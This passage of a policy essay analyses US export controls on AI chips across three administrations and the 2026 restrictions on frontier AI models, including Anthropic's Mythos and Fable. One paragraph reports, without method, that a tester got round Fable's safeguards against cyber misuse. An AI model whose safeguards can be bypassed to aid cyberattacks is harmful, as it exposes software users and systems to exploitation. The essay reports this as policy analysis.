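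Neither administration treated allies as its president's reputation might suggest. Biden's officials negotiated more, but they imposed their first major rule unilaterally, and their last one put most EU members in a lower tier. Trump's officials were often abrasive towards allies, but they used private pressure to get the Dutch government to block exports of ASML's best machines to China.

The largest change in doctrine came between two Democratic administrations. Biden had been Obama's vice-president, yet his government adopted much of what Obama's science advisers had warned against less than six years earlier. Some of the same people were involved, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who sat on the council that issued the 2017 report and later chaired the organisation that hosted Sullivan's speech. That organisation's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists former officials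 of both the Obama and Trump administrations among its advisers. This fits Porter's account of a foreign policy establishment that outlasts presidents, but not his claim that its habits keep policy the same, because here the establishment remained but its views changed.

### A stronger rival and a more important technology

That change of mind could simply have been a response to China's progress in chips and AI. In January 2017 no Chinese company was among the world's 20 largest chip companies. China's contract chipmakers were at least one and a half generations behind in volume production, and no Chinese-owned company produced memory chips in commercial quantities. By early 2025 SMIC was making chips of the seven-nanometre class without ASML's most advanced machines. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, 40 percent of the AI chips it made for Huawei were usable, double the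 share a year earlier. DeepSeek had released a model comparable to one that OpenAI had introduced four months before.

AI had also become far more important. The chips at issue in 2015 were for scientific work, including simulating nuclear explosions. By 2022 similar hardware was training AI models, and every year leading developers were multiplying the computing power they used. Officials had been following the technology for years before the October 2022 rule, and Sullivan's argument depended on AI's importance. Public excitement cannot explain the rule, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the following month.

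It is hard to infer from steadily tighter controls that successive governments had the same attitude, because the danger they were responding to may also have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger from Chinese computing tripled between one administration and the next, and that the new government cared half as much about any given danger. If controls were proportional to both, they would still become 50 percent stricter (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). An observer would see continuity and miss the large change in priorities.

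Looking only at the months around each handover reduces the problem, because neither China's capabilities nor AI changed much in that time. Neither handover brought an abrupt change in policy. Trump introduced no major new chip control in his first year, and Biden kept the ones he inherited. The main steps came later: the listing of Huawei 28 months into Trump's term, and the controls on China as a whole almost 21 months into Biden's. In the earlier cases too, presidents seldom relaxed controls soon after a change of party. This is evidence against the simplest version of the one-government account, in which a new president quickly remakes the policy. It is weaker evidence against a version in which new officials need a year or two to settle on a policy and write the rules.

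American policy also had some influence on the growth of Chinese capabilities. Once Huawei could no longer rely on TSMC, it had a stronger reason to develop production with SMIC, and BIS later treated that production as a reason for further controls. Some of the tightening under Biden may therefore have resulted from decisions by Trump that another president might not have made.

The US government dismantled export controls when its rival weakened at the end of the Cold War. China kept getting stronger between 2015 and January 2025, so the evidence from these years cannot show whether any of the three administrations would have relaxed its chip controls if China had fallen behind.

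## Evidence from the second Trump administration: AI chips loosened and tightened

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 intending to reverse much of Joe Biden's AI policy, and the law gave him wide power to loosen the chip controls. Any controls that survived under Trump are unlikely to have survived because he agreed with Biden, so his second term is the hardest test so far of the structural account. The test is imperfect because Trump's first administration started some of these controls, including the listing of Huawei and the rule on chips made for Huawei in Taiwan.

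### The H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The administration's first important decision on chips tightened the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China now required a licence, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay just below Biden's limits. The company expected a charge of about $5.5 billion. Early that year, Rhodium Group had predicted that the government would probably extend controls to chips below the limits. It also expected new proposals aimed at stopping Chinese developers from building leading models with American technology, and judged that the goals of the AI Diffusion Rule "overlap neatly" with Trump's priorities. Because Rhodium Group made this forecast before Trump acted, it is better evidence for the structural account than an explanation offered afterwards would be.

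On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The same day, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese firms use American chips to train AI models. The administration freed friendly countries from Biden's caps but kept up the pressure on China. The administration took 18 months to replace the rule.

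The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would allow sales again, after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Huang argued that the United States gains more if China depends on American-designed chips than if it goes without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a television interview that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and a Chinese regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China.

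A reversal this quick is very hard to explain by structural causes, because the president, the rival and the chip were all the same. One possible structural explanation is that China had restricted exports of rare earths in April, causing a shortage that threatened American factories and would have put pressure on any president. But that pressure cannot explain the revenue share, which did nothing to make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The share also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. It would collect $150 million on $1 billion of sales, so refusing a licence now meant lost revenue for the government as well as for Nvidia.

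### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Companies on the Entity List could often keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. In late September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. In early October China announced broad export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year. BIS (2025) set its suspension to end on 9 November 2026, unless it extended the date.

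This is the clearest case of bargaining in Trump's second term. BIS stopped closing a loophole that officials had thought worth closing six weeks earlier, although the loophole had not changed. Another government might have made a similar trade, though, because Farrell and Newman's theory applies to Chinese chokepoints as well as American ones. In December 2024 China answered Biden's latest chip controls by banning exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, and Biden's officials kept the controls. But they never faced the threat of a general rare earth shortage, which would have hurt many more industries.

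### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved these sales to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Making chips for China must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, the Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

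The rule also limits the number of chips. A company can send China at most half as many of a given chip as buyers have bought for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, and assumed that 85 percent went to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

AMD's comparable chip brought the total to nearly 900,000. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, so the cap was well below demand. It was still generous compared with Chinese production. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the policy institute IAPS, described 900,000 chips as about two years of Chinese output. That comparison is uncertain, because the paper also cited an estimate that China could make between 227,400 and 606,400 comparable chips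 a year, which would put the cap at one and a half to four years of output.

The H200 scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure of processing performance, more than three times the limit of 4,800 that Biden's officials never raised. Allowing its sale to China was therefore the largest loosening of the chip controls since they began in 2022. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20 and called its sale a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy of denying computing power to rivals. It also warned that because the H200 uses the same memory as Nvidia's newer B200, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which would have 1.7 times the total processing performance. The rule's test covers capacity at chip factories and might miss a shortage of memory.

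In effect, Trump's officials returned to the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Some of the strongest critics of China in Congress were also willing to let the limit move. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, proposed to Lutnick a rolling threshold that would have capped China's total AI computing power, from imported and Chinese-made chips, at 10 percent of America's. The committee and the administration both accepted a limit but disagreed about how much computing power China should have.

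### Chips for allies and the Gulf

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates the same week that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. During the trip, the United States and the Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised matching investment in American data centres. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

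These permissions were large by Biden's standards. The Institute for Progress's comparison implies that one B200 has the processing performance of about 2.3 H200s, and the GB300 is at least as powerful as the B200. G42 could therefore obtain the equivalent of at least 79,000 H200s, or 79,000 H100s, which have the same processing score. The AI Diffusion Rule had ordinarily capped the whole of the Emirates at about 50,000 H100s, although approved data centre companies could exceed the cap. The Gulf states still needed licences, so Washington could offer them in exchange for investment, a strategy Winter-Levy calls leverage.

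The administration also promoted exports more broadly. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies help with finance and diplomacy. Phenomenal World likened the wider plan to a simplified version of the AI Diffusion Rule because both asserted American zones of influence. In December 2025 the State Department added Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Singapore was one of its first members, but less than a year later BIS required a licence to ship advanced chips there because they might end up in China. Partnership with Washington therefore brought no general exemption from licensing.

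The administration also considered a much stricter system. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described a draft that would have required approval to export more than 1,000 GB300s to any country, including the 18 partners that Biden had exempted. Buyers of 200,000 or more would in practice have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The administration was therefore considering tighter controls on allies than Biden's within months of letting China buy a chip that Biden's officials had denied it. A wish for bargaining power over every country could explain this combination, which rivalry with China cannot explain.

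### Chinese-owned subsidiaries

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it accidentally raised doubts about an older control, the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved this requirement into a different section of the regulations, as part of its worldwide licence requirement. Exporters could therefore reasonably ask whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips.

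More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence for H100s, but a Singaporean company did not. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the guidance as confirming an existing rule. BIS added that legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

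The guidance is good evidence that Chinese buyers remained the target of the controls, because officials who disowned Biden's last rule took care to preserve its restriction on them. But the long delay is evidence that the government was not intent on denying chips to China, since it left exporters unsure about a central control for a year.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Even with that control in force, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position without abandoning it.

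An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Export law treats awareness that this is highly probable as knowledge. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, and it applies to later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H200s to serve local banks and then decides to rent 800 of them to a company in Beijing, it needs a licence for the change, even if it bought the chips from someone else after their original export.

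The unit is the score that BIS has used for individual chips since 2022. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which gives 15,800 units each. The threshold in named chips is therefore:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s
- 760 ÷ 2.27 ≈ 335 B200s, which would fill about 42 standard servers of eight chips

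This is a small cluster for AI. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as H100s, and the threshold is a little over a third of that number. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as a unified whole. Three sites that each provided 300 H100s to Chinese customers would therefore exceed it only if they were linked in this way. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from other customers'.

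Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, noted an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. She also reported that Commerce would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List.

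The rule also restored the licence requirements for countries that BIS had covered before the AI Diffusion Rule and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, five months after the government restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter.

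### The old rule and the new one

| Matter | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a licence | Every country, with exceptions for 18 partners and for small or approved buyers | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| National caps | 790 million units for most middle-group countries, 2025–2027 | None |
| Chinese-owned companies abroad | Licence needed; refusal likely | Licence needed |
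| Renting to Chinese companies | No general licence requirement; conditions for approved data centre companies | Licence needed above 12 million units |
| American cloud companies | Could build abroad, within limits on the share of their computing power outside the United States | Can receive chips in the five added countries without a licence, subject to reporting |
| Model weights | Licence needed for the most capable unpublished models | No control under this rule |
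| Foreign-made chips | Foreign direct product rule applies worldwide | Same |
| Enforcement | BIS never enforced the new requirements | In force since 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing services |

The new rule is much looser for most countries. Poland and the other EU members that Biden's officials had put in the middle group now face neither a cap nor a general licence requirement. American cloud companies no longer have to keep half of their AI computing power at home. But the new rule is stricter for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule let any company in the middle group import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A licence is now required for less than half that number if a data centre rents them to Chinese customers.

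Some rows also fit the idea of a constant national interest better than others. Both administrations restricted Chinese-owned companies abroad and kept American control over foreign-made chips. They disagreed about ranking allies, setting country caps and controlling model weights, where the connection with China was weaker. Biden's officials had justified the worldwide requirement as preventing diversion to China, but Trump's officials pursued the same aim by naming five countries and the tenants of data centres.

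The new rule left at least one gap, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) pointed out in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Export controls are hard to apply to chips that never leave the country, so the gap may reflect the limits of BIS's legal powers. The House committee had nonetheless asked Lutnick in August 2025 to hold remote access at American cloud companies to the same standard as chip sales.

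### Why the administration tightened in November

The rule could have been a return to the structural norm after a period of loosening. Morrison Foerster took this view, calling the long-term trend since October 2022 "clear" although it advanced "in fits and starts". The idea of restricting remote access predated that month's events. In early 2025, Rhodium Group expected tighter restrictions on cloud computing. The House committee requested them that August, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* discussed remote-access rules in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* then reported that officials might share a rule with industry as soon as September.

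The H200 policy is hard to reconcile with this explanation. BIS required a licence to rent Chinese companies the equivalent of 760 H200s in Malaysia, but was prepared to license the sale of up to 850,000 H200s to buyers in China. Both transactions require permission, and the chips for rent may be newer models that China cannot buy. Even so, a government mainly concerned with limiting China's total computing power would have little reason to police small rentals while approving sales on that scale. The two policies are more consistent if the government wanted to decide what China obtained and on what terms.

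Others saw the rule as a response to scandal. Huang resigned from Nvidia in the week before BIS issued it, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to lead the Singapore company Megaspeed International. According to Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair, and Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule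 could help the department push back on criticism.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because officials had been working on such a rule for months and the published text ran to 132 pages. They may have added Singapore or lowered the threshold at the end, and comparing the text with the earlier draft would show whether they did. Nvidia acted before the government did. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that the company's overseas partners had to keep at least 51 percent of use non-Chinese. Under that quota, a partner with 10,000 B200s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, whereas the government's rule requires a licence above about 335.

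A defender of the structural account could answer that officials learned something new about the danger from the scandal, and the scale of diversion may have surprised them. Nanos and colleagues estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the H200 policy would allow China to buy openly.

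Part of their public evidence came from trade statistics, in which China records importing 75 times as much from Taiwan in servers, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap reveals trade through third countries but does not prove smuggling. The gap also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues inferred that many were AI servers because prices averaged $350,000 to $450,000 for those coming from Indonesia and Malaysia, which rose sharply in 2026.

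But the House Select Committee had already concluded that DeepSeek bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, as Phenomenal World recounted in 2025. The administration knew of this allegation when it suspended the affiliates rule and relaxed its H200 policy. Political embarrassment therefore explains better than ignorance why it acted when it did.

Who wrote the rule also suggests that politics inside the government played a part. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Allison's theory of bargaining among agencies predicts that policy will change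 when another department takes over, and here it did. However, the announcement does not show what each agency wanted, and Trump himself had made the main decisions to loosen controls.

The rule may also have been a bargaining move against Beijing, since the Treasury was involved and its secretary, Scott Bessent, had led trade negotiations with China. Washington had already issued one control, the affiliates rule, and then traded it away. It could also bargain with the new rule by granting or refusing licences, extending the 90-day deadline or changing the threshold after the public comment period. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The United States still put the rule into force two days later.

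This does not rule out bargaining, because a control has little value in a negotiation until it takes effect. Suspending the rule in exchange for a Chinese concession would be strong evidence of bargaining, as it was with the affiliates rule. Instead, by early December 2026, American companies had begun to lose business because of the rule. Nanos and colleagues cited reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues valued the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Accepting losses on this scale is better evidence that a government is willing to restrict exports than leaving an old rule in place.

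### Had the earlier consensus broken down?

Phenomenal World argued in October 2025 that the consensus behind Biden's controls was collapsing. When the administration asked for advice on AI policy that March, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China the leading American hardware. By summer, Huang was openly asking for access, Lutnick was defending sales, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, led officials who thought controls were largely ineffective and wasted potential earnings. Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter that resuming H20 sales was a strategic mistake.

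On this view, the consensus had depended on a temporary overlap of interests. Security officials wanted to weaken China, and technology companies could accept controls while they had plenty of customers elsewhere. Once the companies needed new markets, that overlap ended. China's rare earths gave it a means of retaliation that Washington could not quickly remove. DeepSeek's success also seemed to discredit the controls, because the company had either succeeded without restricted American chips or obtained them illegally.

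DeepSeek's success partly reflected an early gap in the rules, a third possibility that the argument about the company leaves out. It could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek admitted that its limited access to American chips was a significant impediment, and its efficient methods made computing power more valuable but did not replace it. Chinese demand supports this account. Companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay that much if Chinese suppliers could easily provide an equivalent.

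The dispute was also narrower than it appeared. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, asked for wider sales of American technology but accepted export controls on the most advanced chips. The January 2026 policy covered the H200 but left Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial. Phenomenal World itself observed that the line between permitted and forbidden technology had never been fixed, citing Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2022 whether the United States should cut 15 or 85 percent of its technological ties with China.

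The agreement to keep China behind therefore survived, but there was no agreement on how far behind. IAPS pointed out that no law prevented officials from extending the January policy to Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin generation, and it thought doing so would fit the administration's conduct. Nanos and colleagues concluded in December 2026 that "the status quo is not coming back", although Huang had by then returned to his post at Nvidia. Their forecast may prove right about diversion through Southeast Asia. It is less secure for direct sales, because the administration had closed the rental route but left its H200 policy in place.

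## Evidence from restrictions on AI models in 2026

The US government began restricting finished AI models much later than chips. BIS never enforced Joe Biden's control on model weights, so every model restriction that companies have had to obey dates from 2026, during Donald Trump's second term. A change of president therefore cannot explain these restrictions, but advances in AI might. In spring 2026, AI models became much better at finding weaknesses in software, and officials who had promised to leave AI companies alone began deciding who could use the newest models.

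### Mythos and the executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). OpenAI had earlier restricted a model of its own, releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

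The government first intervened when Anthropic proposed relaxing its own restriction on Mythos by giving access to about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was not a constraint. No export control covered Mythos at the time, so officials had to rely on persuasion.

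This was a sharp change for the administration. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order asking developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with possible military uses. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. The Commerce Department had just agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models.

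Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with officials. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

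The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of these tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. It saw a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to security against cyberattacks and other external threats. It also warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

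### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, to far fewer customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Officials then learned that a tester had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter.

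Rozenshtein set out the two sides' differing accounts of what led to the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. It had received only oral evidence from the government. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set a transparent and fair process.

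The order applied only to foreign nationals, but checking passports at registration would not be enough to separate them from other users. Many businesses build AI models into their own software, so a request from an American company's account may come from a foreign employee. Greenberg Traurig warned that letting those employees use a restricted model, even indirectly, could count as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

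Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The other G7 allies got no exemption either, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). Yet Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before launch.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, he allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable, although Fable had more safeguards. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

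Anthropic regained its customers when the department lifted the controls. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, it agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

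### Whether a reply from a hosted model is an export

It is unclear whether a developer exports anything when a foreigner gets an answer from a model on an American server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that it does, especially when the foreigner is inside the United States. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and someone using Fable sees its answers but not its weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having only potential access to technology is not a release.

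The department's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory with access to a model might eventually copy much of what it can do through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But Harvard Law Review compared distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. This is possible but laborious, and BIS does not treat releasing object code as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for a well-funded laboratory determined to copy a model. However, an order meant to stop such laboratories could have named them without also covering people such as a German accountant.

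The two provisions the department cited also fit the case poorly. One of them, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick's letter applied to citizens of every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible.

The other provision, from ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about it in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the same part of the act requires. They also asked whether it had tested every comparable model against the same standard and whether,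 before issuing the order, it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem.

Other legal routes also had problems. Rozenshtein's theory that particular answers could count as controlled technology would support a narrower order than Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models themselves. The department could have put the models on the Commerce Control List, but the only entry designed for model weights came from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had refused to enforce. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind those sanctions does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued the government over the order on 23 June, made this argument.

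Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for software that is already widely available. That defence was also doubtful, because if users of a hosted model receive only its answers, Anthropic had not made the software itself available to them. The company could hardly win both this argument and the argument that users receive only answers, although it needed only one of them.

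Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal authority at least plausible. Even so, the law's weak fit suggests that officials improvised. Improvisation alone does not show whether the causes were structural, because any government facing a danger that no law was written for would have to use the laws it had.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The government approved a general release on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington. The government did not use an export order. The article argued that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name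 only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an anonymous source who expected Gold Eagle to give the White House control over which companies could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. A White House official told CNBC that the companies still made all decisions about the timing and scope of their releases, which is hard to reconcile with the events of June.

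Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, so no single agency is responsible.

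The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the document. Secrecy favours the large developers, which have seen the rules, over smaller ones that have to guess whether their next model will count as state of the art.

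Foreign customers also face uncertainty about access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* found it unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. Americans also have to wait during the government review, so foreigners are at a disadvantage only afterwards, while access is limited to the chosen partners. For GPT-5.6 this partner-only stage lasted 12 days, about an eighth of the three-month lead that the best public closed models had over downloadable ones in December. Most American companies were not partners either.

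The stage may be longer for the most dangerous capabilities. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By then it was hard to tell which limits a company had chosen and which the government had asked for.

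### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The reported request concerned what the companies could study rather than who could use their products, so it would be neither an export control nor an access restriction.

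VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

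The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

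The NSA disputed reports that a pause had been requested, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026), but VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for one and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The disagreement may be partly about words, because officials could have asked for tighter security around the work without thinking of this as slowing AI.

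If the reports are accurate, the request is better evidence for structural causes than the June order is. It went to both Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon in court, and OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon. It also came from the NSA, which has tried to control knowledge of cryptography since long before Trump. The agency wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s, and the 2026 request was apparently meant to keep methods of breaking encryption from spreading.

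VandeHei also reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. Without the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same standard to every developer.

### A government opposed to regulation becomes a gatekeeper

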